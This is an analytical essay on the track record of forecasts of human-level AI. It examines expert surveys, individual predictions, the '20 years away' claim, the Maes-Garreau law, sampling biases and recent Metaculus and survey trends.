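People began surveying AI researchers in large numbers in the 2010s, just as neural networks started winning contests. The surveys showed that most researchers agreed with neither Brooks nor Kurzweil. Most of the dates they gave for human-level AI are still in the future, but they also gave dates for dozens of smaller achievements, and many of those dates have now passed.

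### Three surveys

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first of the three main surveys and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* in May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) repeated the survey in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*.

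| Asked in | Who | Replies | Event | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups, from philosophers of AI to its most cited authors | 170 of 549 (31%) | Machines can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2025 | 2061 |
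| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 of 2,652 (20%), of which 296 were usable | Machines do over 90% of paid tasks better than the median worker | 2034 | 2060 |

The early date in the first survey is partly due to who answered. One of the four groups had attended AGI conferences in Oxford, and 65% of them replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek AI association. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers. Its median date was 2040, while the other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had also stayed away, so they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied to answer. Only three did. All three gave earlier dates than their group's average, but three answers are too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away.

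Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48% of respondents. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, although these three accounted for most of the progress in the decade that followed.

Opinion may already have shifted by then. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 100 of 123 people said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. However, that is a stricter standard than doing most jobs, and the audience was different.

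The two later surveys gave almost the same date, which is odd because the 2019 survey used an easier definition, under which machines only have to beat the median worker at nine tenths of all tasks. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, using the 2016 definition, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The combined date for these 49 had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group is small enough that the change could be chance.

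Over the same three years, researchers became more optimistic about particular tasks. They gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys. The forecast for an AI-written novel reaching the New York Times best-seller list moved from 2059 to 2034. Yet respondents who expected these tasks early were no more likely than others to expect human-level AI early. Few respondents seem to have based their forecasts of human-level AI on their forecasts for particular tasks.

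### How the wording changed the answers

Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents a different version of the question about human-level AI: when would all occupations be "fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people? Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. But the combined forecast was 45 years for tasks and 122 years for jobs.

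The people who got the second version had just estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Perhaps going through real jobs reminded them how much each one involves. They expected machines to take over their own job very late, with median estimates ranging from 80 years among those who had studied in Europe to 124 among those who had studied in North America. AI research is itself a task, so it's hard to see how machines could do every task in 45 years but take 80 to do AI research.

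A smaller change of wording had a large effect too. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked 27 of the people they had recontacted when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was 40 years. They asked another 22 how likely it was to exist within 40 years. The median answer was 10%. Across the main 2019 survey, asking for a year instead of a probability shortened the wait by about 43%. (The paper prints 57%, but that is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale.)

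Forecasts also varied by region. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citations made no clear difference. If knowledge of the field were driving the answers, we would expect the most knowledgeable respondents to answer differently from the rest.

Even the method of combining survey answers can change a forecast by years. Grace and colleagues averaged all respondents' probabilities from a 2016 survey and got 2025 as the date when AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games. Zhang and colleagues built a typical respondent's probability curve from the same answers and got late 2033.

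The surveys still suggest that most machine-learning researchers thought human-level AI would probably take several decades, and that few had a worked-out view. A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI in 2061" is far too precise a summary of their answers.

### What individuals said

Forecasts from interviews varied even more. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI and asked each for a year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. According to the chapter on the site of his publisher, Packt, five declined and 18 answered, most anonymously. The guesses ranged from 2029 (Kurzweil) to 2200 (Brooks). Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives the average as 2099.

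The median of Ford's list is 2093, so Brooks's guess doesn't explain why the average is so late. Three people guessed exactly fifty years and three exactly a hundred, so some of them were probably choosing a round number rather than calculating. Fame doesn't obviously explain the late dates either, since highly cited researchers in the 2016 survey gave much the same dates as everyone else.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had built the network that won in 2012, told Maclean's in March 2016 that human-level AI was more than five years away and refused to say anything beyond that (*The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*). He thought it wasn't close because existing networks were too small. The brain has about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and he believed a machine would need as many adjustable numbers to reach human level. The largest networks of the day had about a billion,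 a million times fewer.

Hinton's forecast of "more than five years" was right, but his argument from size has held up less well. LLaMa-3.1-405B still has about 2,500 times fewer connections than the brain by Hinton's measure, yet it can pass for a person in a short conversation. It is not human-level, but networks have needed far fewer connections than he supposed to do much of what people do. Hinton later changed his mind about how far off human-level AI was. He told Ben Lazarus of The Spectator that many people think AI will get smarter than us soon, in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years".

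Shakirov was much bolder in 2016, and argued that human-level AI was reasonably likely within five to ten years. The argument went like this:

1. About 70% of the human cortex deals with things like vision, speech recognition and learning from reward, and neural networks already did these at about human level.
2. The remaining 30% has much the same structure, so it shouldn't be much harder to match.
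3. Networks had taken less than three years to go from first winning the image contest to beating people at it.
4. So reasoning and complex language might also fall within a few years.

The second step is the weak one, because two patches of cortex can look alike and still do jobs of very different difficulty, just as two similar chips can run very different programs. The forecast's ten years end in 2026, and the best models still can't replace an ordinary colleague.

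But Shakirov also noticed that language models improved as they grew, which most of the survey respondents seem to have missed. Perplexity measures how unsure a language model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means it is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. In one series of experiments, quadrupling the size of the network's hidden layer had cut perplexity from 38 to 27. Shakirov expected larger networks and more text to bring it below ten, and thought that coherent stories and common sense would follow as "a mere consequence", possibly that same year. Companies later built chatbots in quite a similar way, but ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022.

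In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He based this on the speed of recent progress in deep learning and on long conversations with technical advisers who thought it a real possibility. Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts partly to check whether their failure was a reason to doubt an estimate like Karnofsky's.

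Karnofsky's estimate of a one-in-ten chance by 2036 was close to what machine-learning researchers believed, though some readers found it alarming. Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2016 survey puts the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 14%. Karnofsky didn't need a best guess, since he was deciding whether the risks deserved money now, and a one-in-ten chance was plenty for that. But nothing that happens by 2036 can prove such a modest claim wrong.

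### The 2016 milestones, ten years later

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 specific achievements, and we can check some of those forecasts. In the table, the forecast is the year by which the researchers' combined answers gave the achievement a 50% chance of happening. An error of "3 years too late" means AI managed it three years before the forecast year.

| Task | Forecast | Met | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
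| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 1 year too late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | 5 years too late |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least 1 year too early |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | Not by 2023 | At least 4 years too early |
| Beat the best Go players after practising no more than they do | 2034 | Not by 2023 | Not yet due |
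| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2022 | 2 years too late |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
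| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026, in part | Up to 33 years too late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2025 | At least 3 years too early |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2024 | Not by 2025 | At least 1 year too early |

Most of the dates up to 2023 come from *Through a Glass Darkly* by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had three judges help with the doubtful cases. The Atari date comes from Zhang and colleagues, who, unlike Alexander, count DeepMind's Agent57 as a success.

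Alexander judged that the 2016 researchers had got it "just right", with six milestones predicted too early and six too late. He used only the answers of people who had been asked for a year, which put the history essay in 2023 instead of 2026 and made that forecast look perfect. He was also writing in 2023, when people could check only the short forecasts, and a five-year forecast can be at most five years too late.

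The large errors have appeared since then, in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human score was 90. The research milestone is harder to judge. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that any journal would want to publish, including the Riemann hypothesis. But the survey asked for machines that routinely come up with such theorems and prove them on their own. Alpöge guided Claude through much of the proof, and the conjecture came from Riemann. Even if the milestone isn't counted as met for a few more years, the forecast will have been off by about thirty years.

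I think the most likely reason is that researchers ranked tasks by how hard people find them. Far more people can fold a shirt than solve a Putnam problem. For a machine, the chance to practise seems to matter more. A computer can often check a mathematical answer, so a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from the ones it gets right. Robots have no equally convenient way to practise. Several companies showed robots folding clothes in 2025, but the robots were slow.

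The games don't fit any one pattern. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of StarCraft players on the European server in 2019, three years before the forecast date, but still couldn't beat the best players. Researchers thought Angry Birds would be the first of the 32 milestones AI reached, but AI still hadn't reached it by 2023. Most entrants in the annual Angry Birds contest came from university laboratories with little computing power, and no large company seems to have taken an interest.

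This affects the scoring because respondents to the 2016 survey were forecasting when each task would be feasible, not when somebody would do it. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. A company that put fifty engineers on Angry Birds in 2019 might have won. The forecasts marked "too early" may therefore not have been wrong. Those marked "too late" were definitely wrong, by at least as much as the table shows, since a task must be feasible before anybody does it.

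It is not yet clear whether the same researchers were also too late about human-level AI. They were too late about language, code and above all mathematics, which make up a large part of intellectual work. Other forecasters have since shortened their timelines. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Respondents to the 2019 survey had given human-level AI a 5% chance by 2030. The definitions differ, and the Metaculus forecasters could be wrong. But if AGI does arrive by 2030, it will have come much sooner than the 2019 respondents expected.

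### Driverless cars and radiologists

The best-known wrong forecasts of the period, however, were too optimistic. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it didn't. None of the eighteen forecasts in Brooks's collection that were due by the end of 2025 came true either.

Researchers were less optimistic about self-driving cars than the companies were. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked researchers when a car would drive better than the median person in a wide range of conditions. The median answer was ten years, and most respondents who were asked for probabilities thought it unlikely within five. The 2016 respondents expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027. These dates may still prove too early, but they were more cautious than those in the press releases of companies that were trying to sell cars and satisfy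 investors.

Driving also demands more reliability than most of the tasks in the table. A program that writes one bad essay in a hundred is still useful because someone can throw the bad one away, but a car that makes a serious mistake at one junction in a hundred is too dangerous to ride in. A safe service has to handle thousands of rare situations, and we can learn very little from a demonstration on a sunny day about how long it will take to get there.

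Hinton made a famous mistake within the five-year range he was willing to forecast. At a conference in Toronto later in 2016, he said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025, a year before the end of the longer period, American hospitals were still hiring and training radiologists and couldn't find enough of them. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

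He was partly right on that narrower reading, since programs now match specialists at spotting some conditions on some kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history, discuss it with other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton had predicted the end of the job from one of its tasks. The researchers who answered the 2016 question about occupations, and gave much later dates than their colleagues, were at least thinking about whole jobs.

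## The claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away

The forecasts in Ford's interviews ran from 2029 to 2200, yet people often say that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They mean that forecasters name dates out of habit, whatever the evidence. The complaint usually combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- Forecasters name a date about twenty years ahead more often than any other.
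- The distance doesn't shrink as the years pass.
- Forecasters choose a date just before they expect to die.
- Experts' dates are no better than anyone else's.

Suppose two forecasters each predict once a decade when human-level AI will arrive. The distance (the year named minus the year of speaking) stays the same for the one who always says "in twenty years", but shrinks by ten years with each new prediction for the one who always says "in 2030".

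| Year of speaking | "In twenty years" | Distance | "In 2030" | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2010 | 20 | 2030 | 40 |
| 2000 | 2020 | 20 | 2030 | 30 |
| 2010 | 2030 | 20 | 2030 | 20 |
| 2020 | 2040 | 20 | 2030 | 10 |

A forecaster who always says human-level AI is twenty years away moves the predicted date back every year. In 2010, that forecaster would give the same date as one who always predicts 2030, so testing the claim requires forecasts from many different years.

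Some forecasters have kept a fixed date. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, was thirty years away in 1999 and is now three years away. Moravec mostly moved his dates later. A few famous forecasters are too small a sample to test the saying, so researchers have tested it on a larger collection of forecasts.

### The peak at twenty years

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. People call the collection the MIRI dataset, after the institute's later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is the basis of *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the main source for the claim about twenty years.

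Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median answer for a survey. Some people had predicted only a partial AI, or a superintelligent one. He left those dates unadjusted because there were about as many of one kind as of the other. Some predictions required a judgement call, such as "within thirty years", which could be a range with its midpoint fifteen years away or a deadline thirty years away. The collection includes his own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by when he released the data (Armstrong, *AI timeline prediction data*).

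Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next 75 years, a ten-year band would have contained only 13%. So the predictions do peak at about twenty years. But nearly two thirds fell outside that band, and experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years.

The peak also depends on Armstrong's choices. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the research group AI Impacts later cut the collection to 65 predictions. The group removed survey results, duplicates, repeated forecasts by one person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI, and added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. It also dated predictions differently, using the earliest year by which a person's words implied that AI was more likely than not. "Within a hundred years" therefore counts as a hundred years, whereas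 taking the midpoint would make it fifty.

Under this rule the median distance is 30 years. Armstrong's rule can make people look more optimistic than they are, and AI Impacts' can make them look more pessimistic, because someone who says that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 may expect it much sooner. The most common distance in Armstrong's version of the data is about twenty years, but that figure poorly describes what forecasters typically said.

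### Whether the distance shrinks

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also compared the whole collection with the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They found that the number of years between when a prediction was made and the date it gave for human-level AI looked much the same in both groups, and concluded that recent forecasts probably suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted human-level AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Short predictions fail first, so if people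 always predict the same range of times, the failed predictions should tend to be shorter than the full set. If the lengths are similar in both groups, later forecasters must have predicted shorter times than earlier ones did.

It is better to compare old and new forecasts directly. AI Impacts split its version of the data at the year 2000 and compared the shares of earlier and later forecasts that expected human-level AI within ten years, within twenty, and so on. The shares never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The correlation between the year of a prediction and how many years away it put human-level AI was 0.13. A correlation of 1 would mean that this distance grew perfectly steadily over time, and −1 that it shrank perfectly steadily, as it would if everyone named the same fixed date. The distance therefore hardly changed, and if anything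 it grew slightly.

This result fits the claim that the predicted date keeps receding, but is weak evidence for it, because most of the predictions come from a period of about twenty years. Even if everyone had kept to a fixed date, the time left until that date would have shrunk by at most twenty years over the period. A change that small is easy to miss when some of the predicted dates, such as the year 3012 in a prediction from 2012, are more than a century from others.

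The oldest forecasts do look different, since all six from before 1980 put human-level AI closer than the median of 30 years away. If each forecast had an even chance of being below the median, this would happen only 1.6% of the time. But Michie's 1972 poll, with ten times as many people, had a median of 50 years. The six forecasters had chosen to publish, so their forecasts may be poor evidence of what their colleagues thought.

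Even if forecasts had always put human-level AI the same number of years away, that wouldn't necessarily show that forecasters were ignoring the evidence. AI Impacts points out that under some reasonable beliefs about when AI will arrive, the expected wait stays the same as time passes. McCarthy's "five to 500 years" was an example. A constant distance would count more against forecasters like Moravec, who said that progress could be measured and was bringing the date closer.

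### Dates just before the forecaster's death

Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Under this law, people who look forward to a technology tend to predict that it will arrive at the latest date they could still expect to be alive. Kelly named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, she compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy, and the two matched every time. We know this only third-hand, from Kelly's account of what Rodney Brooks told him, and nobody kept the data. Kelly also searched briefly for predictions of the singularity, and found only that many people expected it within their lifetimes.

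The Maes-Garreau law, which says that people tend to predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, fits predictions of human-level AI poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster was likely to die for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death, about 17% would have fallen that close, so the predictions hardly cluster around it.

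AI Impacts also tested the law by comparing people's ages with how far ahead their predicted dates were. If the law were true, a 30-year-old would tend to name a date about fifty years ahead, and a 70-year-old a date only ten or fifteen years ahead. The correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

AI Impacts suggests that the Maes-Garreau law may still apply to uploading. Kelly explains the law by people's desire to believe they will escape death, and uploading might save them directly, while a machine that does office work would not. This is plausible, but without Maes's data it is only a guess. Schmidhuber suspected himself of something similar when he found a pattern that converged on 2040. Wishful thinking could also affect forecasts without making them cluster near the forecaster's death. AI Impacts proposes checking whether people who expect AI to be good for the world also expect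 it sooner.

### The experts who weren't

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts made very similar forecasts, which is their strongest evidence against relying on AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI. By their count, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead.

The finding came from a misread spreadsheet column. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert, only one for how each person had reached the prediction. One entry in that column was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had this entry. Grace (2016), *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reports that Armstrong and Sotala agree they mistook these entries for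 a list of experts.

An expert who gave an argument could therefore end up among the non-experts. Brooks, Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and Schmidhuber appeared in both groups. Goertzel, who had spent years trying to build an AGI, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life magazine article about Shakey, counted as an expert.

Armstrong supplied a new comparison for Grace's article, using AI Impacts' groups.

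| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists now seem to favour predictions of about twenty years more than forecasters in general do. If predictions were spread evenly over 75 years, 20% would fall 10 to 25 years ahead, and the share among ordinary AI researchers was only a little higher. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour these dates in every group except "others", but warned that the data were very sparse. The percentages for "others" would fit a group of only eight people.

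Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date also differed by group: 2030 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for the remaining group.

These comparisons can't show which group is more accurate, because most of the predicted dates haven't passed. Armstrong and Sotala had a separate reason to doubt experts, which the error doesn't affect. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A chess player finds out within hours whether a plan worked, while an AI researcher who predicts human-level AI may wait a whole career for a single answer.

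They also thought experts could predict routine work better than discoveries. As an example, they said nobody would know how to predict when the Riemann hypothesis will be solved. They added that mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, while nobody knows what discoveries human-level AI would require, if it depends on any.

### Whose forecasts people collected

The differences between groups matter because a collection of forecasts reflects who is in it. Muehlhauser sorted AI Impacts' 65 forecasts by the forecasters' social circles. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from Alexander Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012.

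Muehlhauser gives the size of the remaining group as 29, which is probably a misprint for 19. The first three groups total 46, so adding 29 would give 75 instead of 65. He also says elsewhere that the first three groups cover about 70% of the collection, and 46 is 71% of 65.

More than a third of the forecasts come from interviews that one blogger, Kruel, conducted over about two years. Kruel published most of them on LessWrong, a website created by the institute that had commissioned the collection. Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, had been a leading member of the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspects that people with different contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. There were more to find. According to Zhang and colleagues, AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, counting each answer to a survey.

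Early dates also get more publicity than late ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People prefer to publish surprising views, and someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a worried book than someone who expects it in a hundred. An author writing about life in 2050 will mention AI if they expect it in 2045, but may leave it out if they expect it in 2080.

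People who collect predictions can make this worse. The original dataset recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction, but not Kapor's. It also contained several forecasts of exactly 70 years from people who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collectors left out everyone who had chosen either of the other options.

Selective publication could produce the peak at twenty years by itself, even if people's beliefs were spread evenly. Suppose 100 people expect human-level AI in ten years, 100 in twenty, and so on up to a hundred years, for 1,000 people in all. Suppose also that those who expect it in twenty years are the most likely to publish, because people who expect it later have less reason to write about it and people who expect it in ten years fear that they will soon look foolish.

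| Years ahead | People | Chance of publishing | Published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 30 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 40 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 60 to 100 | 500 | 2% | 10 |

In the example, 30 of the 85 published forecasts (35%) put human-level AI twenty years ahead, about the same share as in the peak Armstrong and Sotala found. Yet only a tenth of the people in the example expect it in twenty years, and none of them has a particular preference for that number.

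Ten years later, if nobody has changed their date, the people who expected AI in thirty years expect it in twenty, so they are now the most likely to publish. Published forecasts still peak at twenty years. To a reader, the predicted date would seem to have moved ten years later, although everyone in the example has kept the same date. To find out whether people really move their dates, we would have to follow the same people over time, or repeatedly survey a group selected without regard to their views.

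The filter in this example cuts the median distance from 55 years to 30, which seems to be a stronger effect than the real filter has. When AI Impacts compared surveys with statements that similar people had volunteered, the survey dates were only about a decade later, and about half of the surveys showed no clear difference. The median date for AI researchers was 2062 in Kruel's interviews and 2051 in comparable statements. For AGI researchers, it was 2031 in the interviews and 2033 in the statements. The comparison is rough, partly because Kruel's interviews are included in both the survey data and the statement data.

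Surveys also have a selection problem. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, who may have entered the field because they were optimistic. AI Impacts treats the gap of roughly two decades between AGI researchers' predictions and those of other AI researchers as an upper limit on how much more this biases the AGI researchers. The bias could be much smaller if AGI researchers knew something the others didn't.

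Grace considered the usual complaint about "twenty years" weak even before she found the spreadsheet error. She had better reasons for distrusting the forecasts, which she explains in *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015). She had looked for the reasoning behind them and found little, and people seemed to mean quite different things by human-level AI.

### What has happened since 2020

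Two newer series of forecasts provide a better test because each repeats nearly the same question. The first is a survey of machine-learning researchers that Grace and her colleagues ran in 2016 and repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers. The second is Metaculus's long-running question about when the first AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours describes how the Metaculus forecasts have changed, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives the forecast as of October 2022.

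| Series | When asked | Date with a 50% chance | Distance in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Researchers | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Researchers | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus | 2020 | About 2070 | About 50 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | About 2031 | About 6 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |

The predicted wait for human-level AI shrank in both series, rather than staying constant as the saying implies. The researchers' predicted date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, so the wait fell by seven years in six. Over the next year, their date moved 13 years earlier. On Metaculus, the wait fell by more than forty years between 2020 and early 2025, whereas a fixed date would have shortened it by only about five. The saying was also wrong at the start of each series, since neither the researchers in 2016 nor the Metaculus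 forecasters in 2020 thought human-level AI was twenty years away.

Between early 2025 and February 2026, Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for human-level AI about two years later, so the wait they predicted grew by about a year.

The size of the change depends heavily on the question. The surveys also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. The researchers' answer rose from 122 years away in 2016 to 142 in 2022, then fell to 93 in 2023. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, find that predicted dates have moved closer both under several definitions and in forecasts based on computing power. They think the agreement between methods strengthens the evidence, but it does so only partly, because the people using these methods had all seen the same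 chatbots improve.

Some of the 13-year shift may also come from who answered. Grace and her colleagues did more than most to avoid a skewed sample. They wrote to every author they could reach at selected conferences and journals, and kept the topic vague in the invitation so that people with strong views wouldn't be more likely to reply (Grace, *FAQ*, 2025). But only 15% took part in 2023, and that year the team drew authors from six venues instead of two.

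Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, many because AI interests them, and this self-selection can make a large difference to forecasts. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), an open survey, collected answers from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The researchers surveyed about a year earlier had given 2047. Progress during the year may explain some of that 17-year gap, but people who volunteer forecasts still seem to expect human-level AI much sooner than people who are asked for them.

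## Whether the failed predictions count against short forecasts today

In February 2026 the forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. People who think such dates are far too early often reply that we have heard this before. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have forecast since the 1950s that human-level AI was near, and every such forecast that has come due was wrong.
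2. Today's short forecasts are more of the same.
3. So today's short forecasts deserve less belief than their authors ask for.

A list of failed predictions can't by itself show that short forecasts today are less credible. Anyone who looks can find failed forecasts, and can also find ignored warnings that came true. The argument works only if there is a reason to think that whatever misled Simon and Minsky still misleads forecasters.

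### Mitchell's four fallacies

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell offers a reason. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, begins with the self-driving cars that newspapers and car companies had promised for 2020. She then quotes a warning that money for AI could vanish "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". It reads like a comment on those companies, but it comes from Drew McDermott's speech of 1984. Mitchell thinks the field keeps going through the same cycle of breakthrough, confident prediction, investment and disappointment because people keep making four mistakes:

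- "Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence." People treat success at one task as a step towards all the others. IBM called its quiz-playing Watson "a first step into cognitive systems".
- "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard." Moravec's paradox is a warning against this assumption. In 2016 Andrew Ng said that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.
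- "The lure of wishful mnemonics." This was McDermott's name, from 1976, for the habit of labelling part of a program with the ability its author hopes it has. He suggested that a programmer with a routine called UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believed it understood. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. A program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions.
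- "Intelligence is all in the brain." Researchers assume that a mind can do without a body.

If forecasters made these mistakes in 1960 and still make them, their new dates will be too early for the same reasons as the old ones. That is a much better argument than a list of failures, because it gives a cause we can look for in today's forecasts.

The evidence since 2021 supports only some of Mitchell's argument. Her examples of the first mistake include a description of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence". Its successors write software and help prove theorems, so the description fit GPT-3 much better than it would have fit Deep Blue. Language models have also learned a great deal without bodies. Misjudging what is easy can make forecasts too late as well as too early, and it probably made the 2016 survey's forecasts for mathematics too late. Her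 warning about the names of tests has held up best, since models that did extremely well on benchmarks still fell short of ordinary employees on Epoch's office work.

Mitchell doesn't say how much to discount a forecast. She criticizes false confidence, which is more a reason to widen a forecast's range than to move it to any particular later date. She also expected the cycle of AI booms and winters to continue. No winter has come in the five years since, though Sarma and colleagues think one is still plausible.

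Sceptics were still arguing from the record in 2025. One of them opened a case against near-term AGI with Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the forecasts about driverless cars and a newer failure. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Three forecasts picked because they failed can't justify a probability that low, but most of the sceptic's case rested on the weaknesses of language models. Amodei's forecast also looks less foolish now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

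### How much failure the record contains

AI's founders were overconfident, but people who argue from the record tend to make it look larger and more uniform than it is. More than two thirds of the best-known collection of forecasts comes from three small groups. Muehlhauser adds that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no view on how fast the field would move. He thinks most early researchers may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about their views.

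Selective quotation makes the early researchers sound more alike than they were. Mitchell quotes Simon's 1960 sentence about "any work that a man can do" but omits the passage on comparative advantage that follows it. She also quotes Claude Shannon, who said in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. But in the same year Shannon told a panel that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success". Sarma and colleagues also repeated an error in 2026 when they cited the finding that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from other people's, which came from a misread spreadsheet column.

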